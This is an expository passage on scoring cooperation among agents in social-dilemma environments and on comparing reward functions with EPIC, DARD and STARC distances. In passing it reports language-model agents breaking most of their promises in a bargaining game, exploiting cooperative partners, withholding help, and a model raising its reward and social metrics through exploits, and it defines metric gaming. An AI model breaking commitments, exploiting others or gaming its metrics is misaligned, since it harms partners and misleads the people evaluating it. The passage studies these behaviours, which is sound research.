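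## Scoring observed outcomes in test environments

Reward correlation can be calculated from the payoffs alone, before the agents act. Researchers who train agents more often let them play and score the outcomes. Many of their test environments are social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain by defecting even though all do better if all cooperate. Two common ones are Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. In Cleanup, apples grow only while someone keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too greedily destroy the orchard permanently.

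### Totals, equality and contribution

Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s total reward over an episode of $T$ steps with $N$ agents. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, calls the group's reward per step its efficiency, $U$. Equality, $E$, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i \qquad\qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

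If all agents earn the same, $E$ is 1. If one of ten agents takes everything, $E$ is 0.1. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put $N-1$ in place of $N$, so that the same case gives exactly 0. They also measure how much the agents contribute to the public good. If $L_i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends on productive work, which in Cleanup means firing a cleaning beam, the group's contribution is

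$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i L_i$$

A fourth score, $M$, applies the equality formula to the $L_i$. It is 0 when one agent does all the work and 1 when the agents split it evenly.

The equality formula assumes that no agent's total reward is negative. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, so its total can fall below zero. Totals of −10 and 20 give an equality of −0.5. Totals of −10 and −30 give 1.25, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfect equality.

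The score also depends on how long the experimenter watches. If two agents take turns cleaning, one of them earns little in each episode, although both do equally well in the long run. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) therefore averages each agent's return over many episodes before scoring the group, which distinguishes turn-taking from an arrangement in which the same agent always cleans. The paper also reports the lowest individual return, because the total can be high even when one agent gets nothing.

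Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Some agents learned from their own reward alone and others from the average of both agents' rewards. A third group used a new method that combines concern for the other agent's reward with concern for equality.

| Agents trained on | Total $U$ | Equality $E$ | Contribution $C$ | Sharing of work $M$ |
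|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The agents trained on the average reward had identical goals and did almost as much work as the third group, yet their total was 42% lower. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned and the other picked apples. Their equality score of 0.06 is also misleading as a sign of conflict. The cleaner picked few apples, but it was trained on the average reward, so every apple its partner picked counted towards its reward too.

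In Harvest, the selfish agents had the most equal rewards, with an $E$ of 0.99, but the orchard was ruined and their total reward was only 0.49. Agents trained with the new method reached a total of 0.72 with an $E$ of 0.96.

### Share of the maximum and gain over playing alone

A total is hard to interpret without knowing what the agents could have achieved. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built CT-Bench, a bargaining game for agents based on language models, so that every board has the same known maximum. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one, using a chip of the matching color to enter each red or blue square. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores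 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it scores 0.

The shortest route takes six moves, so each player can finish with 10 of its 16 chips and a score of 70. The maximum joint score is therefore 140. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the players' scores, and $r_2$ the higher, the share of the maximum and the Gini coefficient are

$$\hat R = \frac{r_1+r_2}{140} \qquad\qquad e = \frac{r_2-r_1}{2(r_1+r_2)}$$

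With only two players, this Gini coefficient ranges from 0 to 0.5. Another measure compares each player's score $r_i$ with a baseline $b_i$, the most that player could have scored without dealing with the other. A game counts as "both beat baseline" only if $r_1 > b_1$ and $r_2 > b_2$.

On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish without the other's help. On another 20, neither can, and on the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, only Red can. In the main experiments, the players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves and later break the promise. Wyse and colleagues had six language models each play against a copy of itself. The models averaged 0.77 of the maximum, but none beat the baseline for both players on any asymmetric board.

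Both results can hold on the asymmetric boards because Red's baseline there is already 70. If Red pays for one of Blue's moves and Blue pays for one of Red's, both finish with 70. Their share of the maximum is 1 and their Gini coefficient is 0, but the game fails the third test because Red has only equalled its baseline. To pass, Red would have to receive more help than it gives. For example, if Blue paid for two moves in return for one, Red would finish with 75 and Blue with 65. The zero on the third test therefore shows that the stronger player never profited from a deal that also helped the weaker one. That is a failure for an agent told to maximise its own score, but the players may still have cooperated a lot.

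The average of 0.77 also has to be compared with the 0.50 that a competent pair would score without ever trading. Such a pair would get the full 140 on the independent boards, 70 on the asymmetric ones and nothing on the rest, and both players would finish on a quarter of the boards. The weakest model, Qwen-3-30B, scored 0.52, and both its copies finished in 26% of games. It broke 94% of its promises.

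### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that have trained together, or that are copies of one another, can share habits that fail with other agents. Melting Pot, a collection of tests from DeepMind, measures whether agents still get good results with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes more than 50 environments, called substrates, and more than 250 test scenarios. Developers may train their agents in a substrate for as long as they like. In the test, these "focal" agents meet a background population that they have never encountered. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adopt the background population's conventions.

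In one visitor scenario, 16 players grow berries that ripen faster when most of the field is a single colour. The four focal players get more reward from red berries, but the 12 background players plant green. The focal players do best by planting green too, although a field of red would give them more reward.

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the focal players. Agapiou and colleagues decided against using all players' total return because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest also recording how the background players fare, to see whether the focal players harm them. This secondary score comes closer to measuring whether one agent's behaviour serves another.

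To make scenarios comparable, Agapiou and colleagues rescale each one so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained on that scenario. In the game Coins, this rescaling made every trained agent look good. Players collect coins of two colours, and taking one of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward. Random play leads to large losses, while mutual defection yields about zero. If random play earned −100, defection 0 and the best agent 10, defectors would score 0.91. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

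In a cooking scenario, the random agent outscored all the trained ones because they obstructed the competent background cooks, while it stayed out of the way.

### Language models in mixed-motive games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents built on language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5 dollars, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. Every agent played with every other, and each made more than 8,000 decisions. The researchers always told each agent to maximise its own points. They then rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

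| Rules of play | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no further rules | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, whose own record is visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with earlier partners' records also visible | 0.23 |
| Players may delegate their choice to a mediator | 0.70 |
| Players may sign contracts with side payments | 0.80 |

The models, the underlying payoffs and the instruction to be selfish were the same in every row, so a score of 0.80 rather than 0.07 cannot mean that the agents cared more about one another. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller reputation system can each sustain full cooperation among rational players. The differences between those rows come from how well the agents used the rules and which of several possible equilibria they reached.

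Individual scores are even less suitable as measures of alignment, because an agent's score measures how much it gained from the game, which may be the opposite of how much it helped the others. In the single-round games, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it had the lowest score, −0.13, because the others exploited it. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated.

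### Why the same score can have different causes

In pure coordination, two players with identical payoffs score 0 out of a possible 2 if one goes left and the other right. Two players who defect in the prisoner's dilemma score a third of the maximum, so this measure ranks them higher even though their interests conflict. Tewolde and colleagues observed actual coordination failures in the stag hunt, which they used as a check. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the equilibrium that was better for both players.

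Gallego's experiment shows how much total reward can change while goals stay fixed. A language model, instructed to maximise the average reward per agent, wrote a single program that all ten agents in Cleanup ran. Since the program had one author and one objective, conflicting goals could not explain a bad result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first programs had an efficiency of 0.45. After three rounds of revision, efficiency reached 1.79 when the model received only the average reward of its previous program, and 2.75 when it also received the equality score and other social metrics.

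Gallego's explanation is that too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same total. The apples run out early if agents clean too little, and if they clean too much, the cleaners do the work while the pickers collect the rewards, so equality falls. The model used the extra scores to work out which way to correct its program, even though none of them measured what the agents wanted.

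Scores for coding agents are similarly hard to interpret. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that agents working together do much worse than one agent given the same total workload. The paper attributes this to poor coordination, but a low score can also come from unwillingness to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies language models in a setting where helpers lose nothing by helping, and separates models that can't carry out the cooperation from those that understand the task but withhold help. Some of the more capable models cooperated less than weaker ones. Explicit protocols improved results for models that couldn't carry out the cooperation, and tiny incentives improved results for those that withheld help, so a developer who saw only the group's total score wouldn't know which remedy to try.

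High totals are just as ambiguous, because selfish play also produces them in some games, such as the dominated-conflict game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same learning method in nine social dilemmas with different degrees of reward sharing. In Coop Mining, where miners can dig iron alone or gold together, selfish agents earned 446 and the best result with sharing was 741. In Clean Up, the paper's version of Cleanup, selfish agents earned 0 and the best result was 1,780. The agents were equally selfish in both games, but their scores as a share of the best known result would be 0.60 and 0.

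Scores also depend on which partners and situations the experimenter chooses. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for five text-based settings, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. All the agents used the same small language model, so teams could compete only on the program around it. The final test used scenarios and partners the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426 of the possible range, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had done much better during development. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting, so the development scores may have measured familiarity with particular scenarios more than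 a general ability to cooperate.

### Raising the score without raising welfare

Agents or developers who are rewarded for a score have a reason to improve the score itself. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) formally defines this problem. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. The server can't see how an organisation produced its update, so it has to reward organisations according to measured performance.

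Kim and colleagues distinguish the metric $M$, which the server observes, from welfare $W$, which is how well the model serves the population it is meant for. (This $M$ has nothing to do with the sharing of work in Cleanup.) Suppose one participant changes its strategy while the others keep theirs, and write $\Delta M$ and $\Delta W$ for the resulting changes. The move is a *metric-gaming deviation* if

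$$\Delta M > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta W \le 0$$

An action games a metric if it raises the metric without improving welfare, and it is "strongly gaming" if welfare falls. A hospital might tailor its updates to a shared model to the cases in a public test set. If the model's test score rises but patients are no better off, the hospital has gamed the metric. If the model also gets worse at diagnosing rare diseases, so that patients are worse off overall, the gaming is strong.

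The definition also applies to the scores used in social dilemmas. Suppose Row defects in the prisoner's dilemma while Column cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0. Wei and colleagues' version of the equality score is then 0. If Column defects too, both get 1 and equality rises to 1, while the total payoff falls from 5 to 2. With equality as the metric and the total payoff as welfare, Column's move is strongly gaming. Contribution in Cleanup has a similar weakness, since it counts how often agents fire the cleaning beam. An agent could raise it by firing at water that is already clean instead of picking apples.

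Agents can produce a cooperative outcome without intending to. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, because greedy agents leave none. Strongly altruistic agents sometimes left apples for others that nobody picked, so the measure of cooperation stayed high while the group's reward fell.

To compare how easily participants can game different designs, Kim and colleagues define a manipulability index. It is the largest value, over all participants and all deviations, of

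$$\frac{[\Delta M]_+}{[\Delta W]_+ + \varepsilon}$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a deviation that raises the metric by 0.05 and leaves welfare unchanged gives 5. If welfare also rises by 0.05, the result is 0.83. Kim and colleagues prove that an index of 0 rules out metric gaming, but this is less useful than it sounds, because the index is 0 only if no deviation raises the metric at all. Even a metric identical to welfare would have an index just below 1 wherever a participant could still make a sizeable improvement. When the metric and welfare use the same units, 1 is therefore the more sensible reference point.

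A second index, the price of gaming, is the share of welfare lost when participants target the metric:

$$\frac{W_{\text{honest}} - W_{\text{gaming}}}{W_{\text{honest}}}$$

Kim and colleagues propose estimating it by running two simulations, one in which participants behave honestly and one in which they chase the metric. This requires a measure of welfare independent of the metric, but many test environments have only the reward. Adding more scores may not help, since Gallego found that a language model prompted to look for exploits could raise the reward and the social metrics together.

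### Comparisons that make a score informative

The simple defence of outcome scores is that users care about outcomes. Someone who runs delivery robots wants parcels to arrive, whether failures would come from rivalry or clumsiness. A measure of shared preferences would be a poor substitute for choosing between two systems that will operate under the tested conditions. Wei and colleagues' agents with identical goals would have scored higher on shared preferences but lower on apples. The defence is weaker when the user wants to repair a system or predict how it will behave under new conditions, because then the cause of the score matters.

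Some of that information can come from baselines. Let $G$ be the total the group achieved, $G_{\text{selfish}}$ the total of skilled selfish agents in the same environment, and $G_{\text{coop}}$ the total of agents trained to maximise the group's reward. The fraction

$$\frac{G - G_{\text{selfish}}}{G_{\text{coop}} - G_{\text{selfish}}}$$

measures how much of the gain from cooperation the group obtained. The scale in *CoopEval* follows this pattern, with universal defection and universal cooperation as its ends. In Coop Mining, a group that earned 600 would have 81% of the best known result, but only 52% of the gain over selfish play.

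The selfish agents have to be skilled, or the baseline will be too easy to beat, as the random agent was in Coins. The cooperative baseline can also be too low. In Clean Up, agents that shared all rewards earned 970, while agents that valued others' rewards half as much as their own earned 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions led to reward, and lets it benefit from others' work without contributing. Training several kinds of cooperative agent and using the best as the baseline is safer. In pure coordination, selfish and cooperative agents have the same rewards, so the two baselines are equal and the fraction is undefined. This is appropriate because there is no conflict to overcome, and any shortfall comes from coordination or learning.

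Testing an agent with different partners provides information that no baseline can. An agent that does well with its own copy may be relying on a shared habit, while one that does well with a generous partner may be exploiting it. Recording both agents' returns helps distinguish these cases. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) suggests a more targeted test, in which the partner is still a copy but has the opposite reward. The agent should keep helping if it cares about copies for their own sake, but stop if it helped only because they wanted the same things.

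## Comparing whole reward functions

An experimenter who can swap a partner's reward for its opposite must already know that reward. The experimenter can then also compare two agents' goals without training them or watching them play, by measuring the distance between their reward functions. Researchers developed the main methods to measure how far a reward function learned from human data is from the one people have in mind. The same calculation can be applied to the rewards of two agents, but its guarantees do not apply in that case.

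Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why training an agent on a learned reward and watching what it does isn't enough to evaluate that reward. The agent may do badly because it was poorly trained, or do well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

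### Removing differences that do not affect behaviour

Subtracting one reward function from another to measure how much they differ doesn't work either. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its values but no decisions, so the difference can be large even when two reward functions lead to the same decisions. It can also be small when they lead to opposite decisions, if all their values are tiny. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give both examples in *STARC*, a paper on standardised reward comparison.

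The remedy is to remove differences between the reward functions that cannot affect behaviour, normalise the scale of what remains, and measure the distance. This distance is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but two different reward functions can be at distance 0.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes potential shaping, the added term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Write $r(s,a,s')$ for the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$. EPIC replaces it with

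$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another. The average reward for leaving $s'$ contains $-\Phi(s')$, and the average reward for leaving $s$ contains $-\Phi(s)$. Adding the first, discounted, and subtracting the second therefore cancels the shaping, and the last term cancels the constant left over. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ignores scale and runs from 0 to 1.

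In the example of the cart that shuttles between A and B, shaping the second passenger's reward turned a step-by-step correlation of 1 into −1. Suppose that, before shaping, both passengers would get 0 if the cart stayed where it was. With all four transitions weighted equally, EPIC's formula gives both passengers 0.275 for the trip from A to B, 0.225 for the trip back, −0.275 for staying at A and −0.225 for staying at B. The EPIC distance between their rewards is therefore 0, as it should be for rewards that differ only by shaping.

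This calculation needed rewards for staying put, although the cart never does. That isn't a problem when someone has written the reward down, but a learned reward may have arbitrary values for staying put because its training data didn't constrain them. If the second passenger's reward for staying at A were 5 instead of 0, the distance would rise from 0 to 0.86, even though nothing about the ride would change.

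Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. It uses a model of the environment's dynamics, which may itself be learned:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that a random action can lead to from $s$, and $S''$ is a state that a random action can lead to from $s'$. The last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

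In one test, Wulfe and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that reached for a target. They learned one reward from numerical labels and another from comparisons between pairs of movements. Under the true reward, agents trained on the label-based reward earned 82.3 per episode, while agents trained on the comparison-based reward earned only 32.8. Yet the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the comparison-based reward (0.165) than for the label-based one (0.182). The DARD distances matched the agents' performance, at 0.050 for the label-based reward and 0.064 for the comparison-based one. However, DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, and it becomes sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly equal rewards.

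Skalse and colleagues also found that the last term in DARD's formula pairs $S'$ with a state reachable from $s'$, and that this transition may still be impossible. They give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed loop whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are 0 all around the loop and differ only on transitions that never occur have a positive DARD distance, even though all policies are equally good under either reward.

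### STARC and its bounds on regret

STARC is a family of distances that remove one more kind of difference between rewards, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over next states. Suppose pressing a button leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 4 for the first room and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 2 for each, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of redistribution, shaping and positive rescaling.

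One way to remove both shaping and redistribution is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and compute

$$c(r)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

where $S'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return that $\pi$ can expect from $s$. The formula expresses how much better it is to take $a$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The second step divides the result by its size, $n(c(r))$, and the third measures the distance $m$ between the two standardised rewards:

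$$d(r_1,r_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(r_1)}{n(c(r_1))},\, \frac{c(r_2)}{n(c(r_2))}\right)$$

If $c(r)$ is 0 everywhere, STARC skips the division. That happens on the cart because only one action is available at each end. STARC therefore puts any two passengers at distance 0, even if one gains what the other loses on every trip. The distance measures only disagreements that some decision could affect.

Skalse and colleagues justify this design by its connection to regret, the return lost by comparison with a better policy. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under the two rewards. Suppose someone replaces $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because $r_2$ rates it at least as highly. Then the loss under $r_1$ satisfies

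$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(r_1,r_2)$$

There is also always some replacement of this kind for which the loss is at least

$$L \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(r_1,r_2)$$

The positive constants $U$ and $L$ do not depend on which rewards we compare. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that optimising one reward could cause a large loss under the other. Any other pseudometric with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. The theorems do not guarantee particular values for the constants, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10%.

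EPIC has a weaker guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved that if $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are the best policies for the two rewards, then

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert r_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1,r_2)$$

where $K$ grows if either policy often visits transitions to which the user gave little weight. The important difference is the factor $\lVert r_1\rVert_2$, the overall size of the reward function, which takes the place of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms, and two rewards disagree about which is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Both also assign 1,000 to passing through a particular wall. The shared 1,000 dominates the comparison and makes the EPIC distance tiny. Yet a robot that optimises one reward will get the worst possible result under the other. EPIC's bound isn't violated, because $\lVert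 r_1\rVert_2$ is enormous, but it no longer limits the loss to a small share of what was at stake.

EPIC distance also gives no lower bound on loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even if they rank policies identically under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no reward distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For instance, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, no policy can lose anything. This objection doesn't apply to STARC, which measures distance for one environment at a time.

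But computing a STARC distance requires knowing the environment, or at least sampling from it. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful limitation, since a developer can use samples from the environment where the agent will work. That seems right when that environment is known. When it isn't known, it is an advantage that EPIC ignores the dynamics, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible later, as with the user whose state A became unreachable.

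To compare the methods, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They then calculated how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimising the wrong reward.

| Distance | What it removes, besides scale | Needs the dynamics? | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping | No | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping | Yes, a model | 0.782 |
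| STARC, L2 norm | Shaping and redistribution | Yes, at least samples | 0.856 |
| STARC, L1 norm | Shaping and redistribution | Yes, at least samples | 0.873 |

The L2 norm, which all the original versions use, is the square root of the sum of squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values. The choice of norm matters more for EPIC. Combining its first step with two versions of a norm that uses only the largest entry reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. All of these results come from small, artificial environments where exact calculation is easy. In the robot-arm simulation, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate STARC from samples. It ranked four rewards in the expected order, but it gave a distance of 0.90, on a scale that ended at 2, between the true reward and a version that differed only by shaping. The correct distance was 0. They suggest that errors accumulate instead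 of cancelling because the calculation adds up absolute values. An estimated distance may be good enough for ranking pairs of agents even when the number itself means little.

### What remains in a one-shot game

In a one-shot game, nothing happens after the players' joint action, so there is no later state for shaping to refer to. If we treat each combination of actions as one option, the only difference left for the first step to remove is a constant, which we can do by subtracting each player's average payoff. The second step divides by the spread. Call the results $x$ and $y$, and give outcomes the same weights as in the correlation formula, so that $x$ and $y$ both have length 1 and their product is the correlation $\rho$. Half the L2 distance between them is then

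$$\tfrac12\lVert x-y\rVert = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\!\cdot\! y} = \tfrac12\sqrt{2-2\rho} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is exactly the Pearson distance. Skalse and colleagues use the same identity to show that EPIC's last step is a halved L2 distance. For the five test games, therefore, the whole apparatus gives back reward correlation in other units. The prisoner's dilemma, with a correlation of −0.69, is at a distance of 0.92. A different norm changes the number without adding information about play: with L1 in place of L2, the prisoner's dilemma comes out at 0.71.

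The Pearson distance does have a useful interpretation, which comes from a different literature. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a part in which the players' interests coincide and a part in which they are opposed. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoff tables, then

$$(A,\,B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2},\,\frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2},\,\frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

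In the prisoner's dilemma, the common part gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 2.5 if only one defects. The opposed part transfers 2.5 from the cooperator to the defector if only one defects, and is otherwise 0.

If both players' payoffs have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the common part has a variance of $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$ and the opposed part $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/2$. These add up to $\sigma^2$, so the common share of the game is

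$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

and the opposed share is the square of the Pearson distance. The table applies this to the test games, after rescaling the payoffs in the dominated-conflict game to equal variance.

| Game | Pearson distance | Common share |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 0 | 1 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Dominated conflict | 1.00 | 0.005 |
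| Matching pennies | 1 | 0 |

The split works for any number of players, so it also improves on the average correlation for groups. With $n$ players, payoffs of equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, the common share is $(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)/n$. Unlike the average correlation, it ranges from 0 to 1 for groups of any size. It still doesn't distinguish two teams of five from a free-for-all among ten, because both have a common share of 0.

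Kalai and Kalai wanted to know what two players should get if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. They were not measuring alignment, so they did not need to equalise variances. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), their shorter account, gives the example of two hot-dog vendors. Each can go to the beach, which has 200 customers, or the airport, which has 80, and they split the customers if they go to the same place. The first vendor makes 3 dollars per customer and the second makes 1. If they act separately, both go to the beach and earn 300 and 100 dollars. The solution adds the highest payoff in the common part, 340 each, to the equilibrium payoffs of the opposed part, 100 and −100, which gives them 440 and 240. They get these amounts if the first vendor goes to the beach, the second goes to the airport, and the first pays the second 160 dollars.

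Such sums require a common currency. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player can decline, which gives both players 0, or make a sacrifice that costs 1 dollar and gives the other player 3 dollars. The players' payoffs have a correlation of −1, and rescaling them to equal variance removes the common currency and makes the common share 0. In dollars, the common share is 0.2 because the sacrifice raises the total payoff. If the other player pays 2 dollars in return, both players end up with a gain of 1 dollar.

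### Why the regret bounds fail when agents choose separately

Like correlation, STARC's bounds don't guarantee good results when two agents choose separately. In the traveller's dilemma, the STARC distance between the travellers' reward functions is only about 0.08, so the bound correctly implies that a single optimiser would cause little loss. If the first traveller could dictate both claims, it would choose 99 for itself and 100 for the other, giving payoffs of 101 and 97. The second traveller's best possible payoff is also 101, so it loses 4 dollars, or 4% of the range from 0 to 101. When the two choose separately, rational undercutting leaves each with 2 dollars, a loss of 98%.

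This outcome is consistent with the upper bound, which applies only when the new joint policy scores at least as high as the old one under one of the two rewards. Both travellers do far worse with claims of 2 and 2 than with claims of 100 and 100, so the bound doesn't apply to the change as a whole, though it does apply to each step. The first undercut, from 100 to 99, earns one traveller 1 dollar and costs the other 3. Each further undercut earns 3 dollars and costs the other traveller 5, until the claims reach the minimum. Each move causes only a small loss under the other traveller's reward, as the distance between the rewards implies, but the losses accumulate because the travellers take turns undercutting each other.

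Agents whose reward functions are at distance 0 can still fail to coordinate, as the coin-tossing players in pure coordination show. A single optimiser would pick a matching pair of actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the correspondences between games and single-agent problems, describes the general point. A common-payoff game is equivalent to a single-agent problem for a central planner who chooses everyone's actions. The equivalence fails for agents who learn independently, because it preserves the best achievable return but not the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick. Holding the other agents' policies fixed turns the problem into a single-agent one, but only while they stay fixed.

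A large distance can be equally misleading about what happens when the players choose separately. In the dominated-conflict game the distance is almost 1, but the lower bound guarantees only that there is some harmful joint policy that is preferred under one of the rewards. Here, that policy is the one Column would pick if it could choose for both players.

Reward distances thus measure what one agent would do to another if it controlled everything. That suits their original purpose, since a system trained on a learned reward is the only optimiser, and the person whose preferences the reward was meant to capture lives with the result. Skalse and colleagues call the multi-agent setting a particularly interesting direction for future work because it introduces dynamics that the single-agent case lacks.

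### Estimating rewards that nobody has written down

People, animals and most language-model agents have no reward function that an observer can look up. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer one from an agent's behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse two obstacles to this. The first is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

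Because of this ambiguity, the same behavior can be consistent with both identical and directly opposed preferences. Suppose two players always defect in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma. If they have the payoffs in the table, the distance between their reward functions is 0.92. If each cares only about beating the other, so that each player's payoff is their original payoff minus the other's, the distance is 1. If both like defection for its own sake and want as much of it as possible from either player, their preferences are identical and the distance is 0. Defection is dominant in all three cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by watching the players defect, however long we watch.

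How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. One of the distances in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) is 0 for any two rewards with the same optimal policies in a given environment. The choice between two such rewards doesn't matter to someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour there, but it may be all that matters to someone who wants to know whether two agents have the same goals. Watching the players in other games would help tell the possible rewards apart. Players who like defection for its own sake would keep defecting where it brings them no other advantage, while players who want to win would give up some of their own score to reduce the other's.

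The second obstacle is that inference needs a model of how an agent's goals lead to its actions. Most methods assume that the agent chooses what is best for it, apart from occasional random errors. Skalse and Abate note that people depart from this systematically, for example in how they discount the future and respond to risk, and they doubt that any model will ever be free of systematic errors. In a game, a wrong model of a player can easily produce a wrong verdict on alignment. An observer who assumes that every player understands the game could interpret GPT-4o's low scores in *CoopEval* as concern for others.

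Errors in the two inferred rewards also add up. Each agent's error is the distance between its true and inferred rewards. By the triangle inequality, the estimated distance between the two agents can be wrong by as much as the sum of these errors.

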